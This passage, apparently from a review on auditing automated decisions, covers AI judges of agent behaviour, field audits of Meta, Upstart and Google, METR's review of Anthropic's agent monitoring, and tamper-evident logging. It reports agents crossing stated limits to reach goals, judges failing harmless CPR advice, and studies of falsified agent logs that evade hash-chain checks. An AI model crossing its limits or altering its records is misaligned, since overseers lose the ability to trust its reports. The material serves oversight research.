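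*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on limits written in ordinary language. Eight models acted as security testers under instructions such as "avoid changing ticket ownership", and could reach their goal only by crossing the limit. In 227 of 1,440 runs, the agent submitted a secret code stored beyond the limit, which proved a violation. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the other runs and flagged 331. A search for the code would have found only 46 of those.

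An expert who had not seen the verdicts then checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. Caldwell and colleagues report that the judge caught 100% of violations, but finding none in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% among all unflagged runs. The judge had passed 882 runs, so it could have missed around 50 violations and caught only about four in five.

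Even when an AI judge detects a fault, the people who could act on it may not find out. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a judge built into a food-ordering agent. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation, and marked 113 of them as failures of brand voice. None led to a failed test, because the developers had not connected the pass-or-fail check to the judge's scores.

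### Agreement with people

Most studies report how often a judge agrees with people, but this measure can mislead when violations are rare. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models agreed with human labels on 24 of 30 runs. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 25, because people had found violations in only five runs. The committee found one of those five violations.

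Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The people flagged 5 runs and the committee flagged 3, so chance agreement is (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30), or about 0.767. Observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is only 0.14.

Kappa can also mislead by being low when raters agree on most cases. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, reports a kappa of 0.839 between its judge and people on whether a norm was violated. On another scale, where annotators chose one label 98.2% of the time, kappa between annotators was zero even though they agreed on at least 94.9% of cases. An auditor should therefore ask what share of violations the judge catches and how often it raises false alarms.

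Agreement between people limits what an AI judge can achieve. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) asked annotators about persuasion, deception and coercion between agents. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) asked whether agents respected their authority and safety limits, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a chatbot's response counted as a listed violation.

| Study | Judge and one person agree | Two people agree |
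|---|---|---|
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | 75% | 68% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |

These AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, which is a good reason to use them. But when two people agree only 68% of the time, it is unclear what a correct verdict would be.

### When judges disagree about the standard

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote requests that force a model to choose between two values. They then had three AI models judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models met OpenAI's published standard for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, and kappa, which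 corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for the three together. The judges would probably agree more on everyday requests, since the study's requests were designed to be hard.

In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm, and the model gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude found this compliant, but o3 found a violation because the response had no disclaimer about financial advice. Both readings are defensible because the standard doesn't specify whether a teaching example counts as advice. The researchers concluded that most disagreements came from differences in interpretation, not oversights.

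A standard can also conflict with itself. All five OpenAI models broke the standard in 9.7% of the scenarios where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. If five quite different responses all fail, there may be no response that would pass.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they checked 16 models against standards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under one OpenAI rule, models should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The judges failed responses that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues say the judges followed the rule's narrow wording over its spirit. That is true, but OpenAI wrote the wording, and a judge that freely ignored it would be hard to hold to any standard.

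An auditor can find out whether the judge or the standard is at fault by giving the disputed cases to several people. If they agree with each other, the judge probably made a mistake, but if they split, the standard needs revising. In Caldwell and colleagues' calibration set, five annotators were unanimous on 68 of 100 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 67. Eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two annotators had also flagged. If the lender's reviewers split over "someone in your position", the lender should decide whether the phrase is acceptable and add the phrase to the standard as an example.

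### A hundred violations in a million decisions

Suppose the lender's log contains 1,000,000 decisions, of which 100 are violations. A judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable decisions. It flags 90 violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable decisions, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

When violations are rare, even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) reports a judge that caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs with a 5.6% false alarm rate. About 60% of its flags were correct because rogue runs were relatively common, at 8.1% of the total. In the lender's log, where acceptable decisions outnumber violations by about 10,000 to 1, the same judge would raise about 56,000 false alarms to catch 95 violations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect with a detector whose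 AUROC was 0.879. It raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

If a person needs five minutes per flag, reviewing 10,089 of them takes about 840 hours. The lender could first send them to a second judge. The table assumes that this judge upholds 90% of the true flags:

| Stage | Violations flagged | False alarms | Correct flags |
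|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second judge upholds 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second judge upholds half of false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

With the 1% figure, people have 181 cases left to read, which takes about 15 hours. But that figure holds only if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. A letter ambiguous enough to mislead one judge will often mislead another, so the real result probably lies between the last two rows. Giving the second judge a different task may help. In one round of *Catching One in Five*, reviewers raised 147 suspected faults, and a verifier instructed to refute them confirmed 85.

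Wang and Gao suggest using a cheap judge for screening and a more careful one for the flagged cases, though they did not test the combination. At their prices, JEV could screen a million records for about $195, while GLM-5.2 would cost about $14,900. But JEV's false alarm rates were between 7.5% and 25.1%, so the second judge would have far more than 10,000 cases to check.

No second stage can recover the ten violations that the first judge missed. An auditor who only wants to know how common violations are can correct for the judge's errors with a standard formula, which Caldwell and colleagues also use:

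true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false alarm rate)

For the lender, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or 100 in a million. The formula works well when violations are common, as they were in *ScopeBench*. When they are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate changes the estimate greatly. If the auditor assumed a rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be about 1,220 violations in a million, and at 1.1% it would be negative.

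### The judge needs auditing too

The judge has the same problem as the trained lender, because its rules are also learned. Like the log's reason field, its stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. *ATBench* (2026) describes cases in which four models all correctly labelled a run unsafe but misdiagnosed the problem. A second model could audit the judge, but its rules would be learned too. If the model that writes the lender's letters learned from much the same text as the judge, both may treat condescension as ordinary politeness.

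The usual reply is that auditors can use judges from several companies and calibrate them against human labels. The evidence on whether judges favour their own company's models is fairly reassuring. In *iOSWorld* (2026), Google's Gemini passed the runs of OpenAI's models slightly more often than OpenAI's own judge did. Ahmed and colleagues found that the average score from three companies' judges was close to the score from the developer's own model.

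An impartial judge can still have blind spots, though. If two judges both overlook condescension, they will agree about a condescending letter and both miss the problem. The committee that missed four of five violations consisted of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which come from three different companies. Five violations are too few to measure a rate, but they show that models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Panels may also add little. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which grades software specifications, the majority of nine judgments agreed with each of two human reviewers only about one percentage point more often than a single judgment did.

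Human labels are a better check, and Dantas and colleagues count evaluation by a model without them as a sign of high risk of bias. But calibration carries over only to similar cases. An auditor who had calibrated GLM-5.2 on R-Judge would have expected it to catch 88% of violations on MCPHunt, but it caught 31%. The lender therefore needs human labels for cases from its own log, and new ones when its letters or its judge change.

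If violations are rare, random samples won't show how many the judge misses. If it missed ten among about 990,000 unflagged decisions, a reviewer who read 1,000 of those decisions at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one violation. The lender could instead plant letters that people have rated disrespectful and count how many the judge catches. This gives a usable estimate for kinds of disrespect that somebody has thought of.

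Narrow questions make a judge easier to check. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a judge and people who checked each requirement separately. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed strongly with people on specific checks of coding agents, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions across a long log. The lender could replace "is this letter respectful?" with "does it comment on the applicant's social standing?" But each such question moves the standard back toward a list of conditions, and a letter can be disrespectful in a way the list doesn't cover.

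## What has continuous auditing found in deployed systems?

Most results come from benchmarks, simulations and old datasets. Auditors have also examined systems in everyday use, including an app store's moderation, the delivery of housing advertisements, a lending model and an AI company's own software agents. None of the outside auditors read a complete decision log as it grew. They worked from whatever they could get through the law, a settlement or the company.

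### Moderation in the Google Play Store

The EU requires large online platforms to publish a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions, and it collects the statements in a public database. In *FairMon* (2026), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a monitor that can read this database directly. Its user can write a fairness rule in one line. For demographic parity, the line is

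trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) − a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε

Here *a* is a favourable decision, *g* is a group, ¬*g* is everyone outside it, and ε is the tolerance. At the lender, *a* would be an approval, *g* would be men, and ε would be 0.05. FairMon calculates both rates from the decisions so far and issues a warning when they differ by more than ε.

As written, the rule doesn't account for chance. If the first man to apply gets a loan and the first woman doesn't, the gap is 100 percentage points and the warning appears. The user can make such early warnings less likely by supplying a starting estimate for each rate, or can limit the calculation to a recent period. Neither option controls the false alarm rate as a sequential test does.

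Baumeister and colleagues first tried FairMon on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. Among people who reoffended within two years, the rule compared how often each group had received a high risk score, and it flagged a violation when the groups differed by more than ten percentage points. FairMon found violations. This tested the tool on a known problem, since ProPublica journalists had reported racial disparities in COMPAS in 2016. The new notation was also shorter, at 13 lines instead of 30.

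In new results for the Google Play Store, Baumeister and colleagues compared the daily share of moderation decisions that Google automated in each language during December 2025. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English, but for German it swung widely, often falling below 80% and coming close to 100% at weekends.

They suggest that Google may have too few fluent human moderators and rely too heavily on automation. The weekend pattern could arise because the German-speaking reviewers work from Monday to Friday, or because the cases that need a person, such as complaints from companies, mostly arrive on weekdays.

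The shares don't show what happened to the human reviewers' cases. Suppose that on a typical weekday Google makes 600 German decisions automatically and people make another 200, so the automated share is 75%. A share of 100% on Sunday could mean that software made all 800 decisions, or that it made its usual 600 while the other 200 cases waited until Monday. Daily counts would help distinguish these possibilities, but an auditor would also need staff schedules and the content to establish the cause.

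It is also unclear which language group is worse off, because the database doesn't record whether a decision was correct. German speakers might be getting more careful moderation than Italian speakers, or just slower moderation. Baumeister and colleagues had no authority to demand an explanation from Google, and they report no change at the company.

### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022, the US government accused Meta of discriminating in how it chose which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta settled within a week. It paid the maximum penalty, $115,054, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

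The system is an enforcer. Advertisements on Facebook compete in auctions, in which Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf. While a housing advertisement runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with the people who could have, and raises or lowers the bids to bring the two closer together. It measures the difference as

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the actual audience|

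Both shares are of impressions, the times a user sees an advertisement. If men and women should each account for half of the impressions but men account for only 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which means a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to reach an even split.

The settlement led to targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, they were:

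| Group measured | Limit on variance | Target share of advertisements | Share that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the wider set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the percentages from Meta's data and got exactly the same figures. That confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse had only totals for each advertisement, so it could not trace them back to individual users. To test the earlier steps, it created a synthetic dataset and examined how Meta's method handled it.

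Meta doesn't store its users' race, so it estimates race from their surnames and where they live, as auditors of lenders do. It assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability reaches 50%, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. In the invented data, the results were sensitive to the 50% cutoff. Guidehouse accepted the cutoff because it is common practice, but that doesn't show that the race figures are accurate.

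Guidehouse also found that Meta had sometimes measured the eligible audience from too few people. Guidehouse looked closely at samples of 385 users or fewer. In a sample of 385, a group's share has a margin of error of about five percentage points, as large as the stricter limit on variance. Guidehouse concluded that Meta had beaten its targets by more than these errors could explain.

### An outside test of the same system

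In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) gathered their own evidence by buying 36 pairs of advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, budgeting $20 for each copy. They labelled one copy in each pair as a housing advertisement, which switched on Meta's mitigation system. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race.

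Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the advertisements with the system on. This favours Meta somewhat, because those advertisements tend to be close to their own average.

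The system also had drawbacks that Guidehouse had no data to measure. On average, advertisements that used it reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. The settlement permits this because its targets cover the mix of impressions, not the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero.

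The targets also count small and large advertisements equally. For race, they allow 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. Imana and colleagues note that Meta could therefore meet a similar target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, but they do not claim that it did.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair-product advertisement. Black users received 60–65% of impressions without the system, 43–44% when the advertisement was labeled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labeled as jobs or credit, so the voluntary version barely changed the audience. The comparison used a single advertisement, repeated three times, but it suggests that the legal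 targets made a difference.

When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it expected court oversight to last until June 27, 2026. Its case page lists five reports by Guidehouse but was last updated in January 2025, so it doesn't show whether Meta met the targets in the final period or kept the system afterwards.

### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an American lending platform whose machine-learning model uses unconventional data, including where applicants went to college. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that using such data could disadvantage applicants of colour. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax worked with two technical firms to examine Upstart's data on applicants and borrowers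 and build alternative models.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two groups by dividing one group's approval rate by the other's. Approval rates of 55% and 60% give a ratio of 0.92, and rates of 50% and 60% give 0.83. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. For Black applicants compared with white applicants, the ratio was below 0.90 in all three quarters with reported results, between early 2021 and early 2022. The exact ratios are confidential.

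The monitor found no single input that appeared to be a close proxy for race, but its method could not test the many combinations of inputs that a learned model can create internally.

An approval gap does not by itself violate US lending law. If the model serves a legitimate business need, the next question is whether a less discriminatory model could serve that need as well. The monitor trained many alternatives and concentrated on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

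| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The points are units of an error measure that Upstart keeps confidential. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was false. If that model overestimates the risk of some applicants, as the monitor's tests suggested, the actual loss of profit could be smaller than estimated.

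Relman Colfax, the monitor, considered Model 2 a workable replacement. It estimated that the average error of Upstart's model would vary by about ten points either way on fresh data. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it deployed the model, so the monitor argued that an alternative within the same range should be good enough.

Upstart wanted to compare the two models on the same data. Suppose its model has errors of 90, 100 and 110 on three batches of loans, and the alternative has errors of 95, 105 and 115. The alternative's average error of 105 is well within the original's range, but its error is 5 higher on every batch. This is a real loss of accuracy, even if it is small, so Upstart had a good statistical point.

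The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This is weak support for the monitor's point, since the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs. The monitor's range is also an odd measure of how much accuracy a lender can give up, because it narrows as test batches are added, even if the business stays the same. The range was ten points either way with five batches and would have been about five with fifteen.

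Neither method could settle how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a racial disparity. Relman Colfax, the monitor, concedes in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a court might agree with Upstart. It also warns that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it has to match the original exactly, and that elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". The warning seems right, since developers optimise the original for the same measure they use to compare the two.

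Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It later adopted the 0.90 threshold, improved the tests it runs before each model update, and agreed to search for alternative models when it finds a large disparity. But it rejected the monitor's standard for deciding when to adopt an alternative model and proposed its own approach, whose benefits Relman Colfax did not verify. The final report gives no figures showing that the gap for Black applicants narrowed.

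Upstart had also replaced the model before the monitor finished analysing it, so the monitor could not recommend adopting Model 2. Upstart replied that such disparities were "an industry-wide challenge" and that its model was among the fairest on the market, National Mortgage News reported in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

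AI developers use agents for much of their own work, and some run audit modules on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes automated monitors that review activity inside the company after it happens and enforcers that can block some actions. The company cites this monitoring as part of its argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the risk that models would act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which describes the company's own audit, and not from the logs behind it.

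METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to safeguards or training. Those abilities are improving quickly, which makes the conclusion fragile. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

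Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to conclude that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Anthropic also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method after hearing the company's comments.

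METR got much more access for its next assessment, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research, than it had in October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could describe the redactions in general terms and state whether its findings depended on them.

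### Did detection lead to correction?

| Audited system | What the auditor saw | What it could not check | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play moderation | A public record of each decision | Whether decisions were right, and who was on duty | No reported change |
| Meta's housing advertisements | Totals from Meta (Guidehouse), or results of its own test advertisements (Imana and colleagues) | Meta's records of individual users | Audiences became more balanced, but smaller |
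| Upstart's lending model | Data on applicants and borrowers | Combinations of inputs, and whether refused applicants would have repaid | Better testing, but no agreed standard for replacing a model |
| Anthropic's agents | The company's internal report | The activity behind the report | METR got more access for a later assessment |

The clearest correction was at Meta, and it began with researchers, journalists and government investigators, who found the problem before continuous auditing started. Guidehouse then checked and reported regularly on whether Meta was keeping to the remedy, using a definition of failure that both sides had agreed on in advance.

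Upstart's monitor could examine the company's model much more closely than Guidehouse could examine Meta's users, but it could not get Upstart to accept its main recommendation. The monitor's authority came from a voluntary agreement that did not specify how much accuracy Upstart would have to give up. Legal force may not fully explain why the outcomes differed, because the remedies also affected different people. Meta could pass the cost of its system on to advertisers, whereas Model 2 threatened the profits of the lenders and investors Upstart depends on.

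The lender could avoid part of the dispute Upstart had by deciding, before its first audit, how large a gap will require a new model and how much accuracy it will give up to close the gap. It would also need to finish each analysis while the model it covers is still in use.

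## How can anyone tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

The lender runs both the loan program and the database that stores its decisions, so an auditor who relies on the log is relying on the lender. Four different things could be wrong with it:

- Someone may have altered a record. An employee could change a refusal to an approval the night before an inspection.
- A record may be missing. A crash could wipe out the last few seconds of decisions.
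- A record may have been false from the start. The program could write "income too low" when it refused the applicant because of the postal district.
- A recorded decision may never have taken effect. The log could show an approved loan whose money never left the bank.

Cryptography is good at exposing altered records but does much less about the other three problems.

### Three records in a hash chain

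A hash function computes a short fingerprint from any piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both a record and the fingerprint before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is record number *i* in a fixed format, ‖ joins two pieces of data, SHA-256 is a standard hash function and h₀ is an agreed starting value. For three of the lender's decisions, the chain might look like this (the fingerprints are made up, and real ones have 64 characters):

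| Record | Decision | Fingerprint covers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:30, approved | Starting value and record 1 | 7c2e |
| 2 | 10:42:07, refused | 7c2e and record 2 | a91f |
| 3 | 10:44:52, approved | a91f and record 3 | 03bd |

If an employee changes record 2 to "approved", an auditor who recomputes its fingerprint gets, say, 5d60 instead of a91f, so the change is obvious. If the employee also replaces a91f with 5d60, the fingerprint of record 3 no longer matches, because it was computed from a91f.

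But if the employee deletes record 3, the auditor recomputes the fingerprints 7c2e and a91f, finds that both match, and has no reason to suspect that a third record existed. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, explains that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. It adds that someone who controls the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute all the later fingerprints. The employee could therefore change record 2 after all, as long as nobody outside the lender had a copy of 03bd.

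### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

The remedy is for someone outside the lender to keep the newest fingerprint and the record count. If a regulator has noted "three records, ending in 03bd", the lender can't delete record 3 or rewrite record 2 without contradicting that note. The note doesn't protect records added after it. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred recent records at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint.

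A single fingerprint is an awkward way to check one record, because the auditor has to recompute everything that follows it. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* builds one from four records by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs until only one fingerprint, the root, is left:

H₁₂ = hash(H₁, H₂)

H₃₄ = hash(H₃, H₄)

root = hash(H₁₂, H₃₄)

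To prove that record 2 is in the log, the lender gives the auditor that record, H₁ and H₃₄. The auditor computes H₂, then H₁₂, then the root, and compares the result with the root that the regulator holds. For a million records, this takes about 20 fingerprints, and the auditor doesn't need to see anybody else's application.

Merkle trees can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used this to audit an untrusted log keeper. The keeper must prove on demand that old entries are still present and that the log is consistent with its past. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses a similar method. Anyone who holds a signed timestamp from a log can later demand proof that the log includes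 the corresponding entry, and a failure to provide that proof is evidence against the log's operator.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions to test what each layer of protection adds. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last record, which had no successor. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. Neither layer caught a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally valid versions of the log and shows them to different people. The recorder caught forks only when it had published its Merkle roots where the operator couldn't change them.

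Bindschaedler and colleagues published the roots on a blockchain. They estimate that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. If the agent acts once a second, an intruder could still rewrite up to about 100 seconds of unpublished history. They consider a blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute cannot agree on a neutral record keeper. A lender and its applicants could probably agree on a regulator or a timestamping service, which would be simpler.

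### Records that nobody wrote

Fingerprints can only protect records that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no check of the log alone can establish that a person approved every email. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature is valid in both histories.

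An auditor therefore needs a record that the audited party doesn't write. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The gateway's record shows the discrepancy but not who caused it, since a person might have sent the fourth email from the agent's account.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then modified one framework to falsify its own log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

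Careful reading is an unreliable way to tell whether a log has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, the best-performing language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

Comparing two records worked much better. Dai and colleagues used a logger outside the software being checked to record the traffic between each agent and its model, the processes the agent started and the files it changed. A program then compared this record with the software's own log and looked for anything that appeared in only one of them. With rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In 15 of those 84, it found real omissions, because one widely used framework had not logged calls it refused to carry out.

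The second record has to come from a source that the false information did not pass through. In another test, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failed software test to "passed" before either the model or the log received it, so the traffic record contained the same false result. The operating system's record of the test program still showed a failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. At the lender, if an applicant overstates her income on the form, every copy of the application will show the same false figure, and only a payslip or bank statement could correct it.

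A simpler defence against omissions is to number the events. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witnesses at each channel an agent must use to act, such as its tool calls and its messages to other agents. Each witness numbers what it sees, so a jump from 17 to 19 reveals a missing entry. If the lender assigned the numbers itself, it could renumber the log to hide the gap. Omissions can still go undetected on channels without a witness.

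### Saving each decision before answering

Honest operators lose records too. Shaw studied a service that decides whether an agent may make a tool call, such as issuing a refund. The service follows the rule "no decision without a record". It saves each decision to a hash chain in a database and waits for confirmation before it responds to the agent. If it can't save the decision, it responds that it is unavailable.

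Shaw checked completeness by having the program that made the requests record every answer it received, then comparing that record with the chain. There were 70 runs, five for each of 13 kinds of fault and five without a fault. The faults included killing the database, cutting the network and filling the disk. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each of those decisions appeared in the chain exactly once.

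Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each save before the data had reached the disk, and killed the database again. Over five runs, the database lost 7 decisions that the service had already returned, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified, as it had after the deliberate deletion of record 3, because the lost records were the newest and losing them only shortened the chain.

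The main experiment had no losses, which is good evidence for the design but doesn't show that losses are impossible. Losses are most likely in the fraction of a second around a failure, and Shaw repeated most faults only five times. Shaw also built both the service and the checker, and didn't test power cuts or a dishonest operator.

The main drawback was speed. On one laptop, the service could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for each customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The result ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. Each customer has its own chain, so customers don't slow each other down much, but the service can add only one record to a chain at a time. A lender would probably never notice the limit, since 58.5 decisions a second is about five million a day. A large social network would need several chains.

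Saving records to disk later barely increased the rate, to 59.6 decisions a second. Each record delayed the chain by 13 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of those, and exchanging messages with the database took longer. On this machine, an operator who chose the riskier setting would lose records after a crash and gain almost no speed.

### Durable receipts

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports a much larger slowdown from waiting for the disk. Its prototype returns each decision with a signed receipt that identifies the record and shows whether the system saved it durably before answering. The prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 242 when it waited. Waiting also raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The slowdown is larger than in Shaw's study because Beshane's prototype does very little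 besides saving the record, whereas Shaw's service spends most of its time on other steps.

Receipts put some of the evidence outside the operator's control. If the lender sent one to every applicant, a refused applicant could later demand the matching record, and the lender couldn't delete it unnoticed. This works only for people who keep their receipts and complain, and it doesn't expose decisions for which the lender never issued a receipt.

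The three systems therefore protect against different failures:

| System | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw's decision service | Every decision that the service returned is in the log | Whether the operator later deleted recent records |
| Beshane's receipts | The operator accepted a particular record and said whether it was durable | Requests that bypassed the system, and forks that nobody compares |
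| Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder | Outsiders can check recorded events without trusting the operator | Events that never reached the recorder, which the design explicitly excludes |

An operator could combine them, since saving before answering doesn't prevent anyone from issuing receipts or publishing roots.

### Recorded does not mean carried out

Saving first means the chain can contain approvals for actions that never happened. In Shaw's fault tests, 287 requests got no answer even though the service had recorded a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two seconds that the client software normally waits. In either case, a cautious client would have given up and cancelled the action. Shaw therefore warns auditors to read the chain as a list of decisions, not of actions.

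Suppose the lender's agent tells the bank to pay out $9,000 and the connection breaks before the bank replies. The agent has no confirmation that the bank paid, so the bank may pay twice if the agent tries again, and the customer may get nothing if the agent assumes success.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this situation by interrupting agents' actions and examining the system the agents were acting on. In 200 cases involving a crash or a repeated request, three simpler designs each repeated the action 117 times. The full design never did, because it gave every action a fixed identifier and the receiving system ignored repeats.

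The agent could avoid repeating an action without knowing whether the first attempt had worked. When Xu switched off the step that checks with the receiving system after a crash, no actions were repeated, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action. With that step on, the agent's software determined the outcome in all 100. The lender's auditor can make a similar check by comparing approved loans with the bank's payments.

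### Stopping or continuing when logging fails

An operator has to decide in advance what a system should do when it can't write to its log. The system can stop (fail closed), or continue and leave a marker showing that an action took place without a normal record (fail open).

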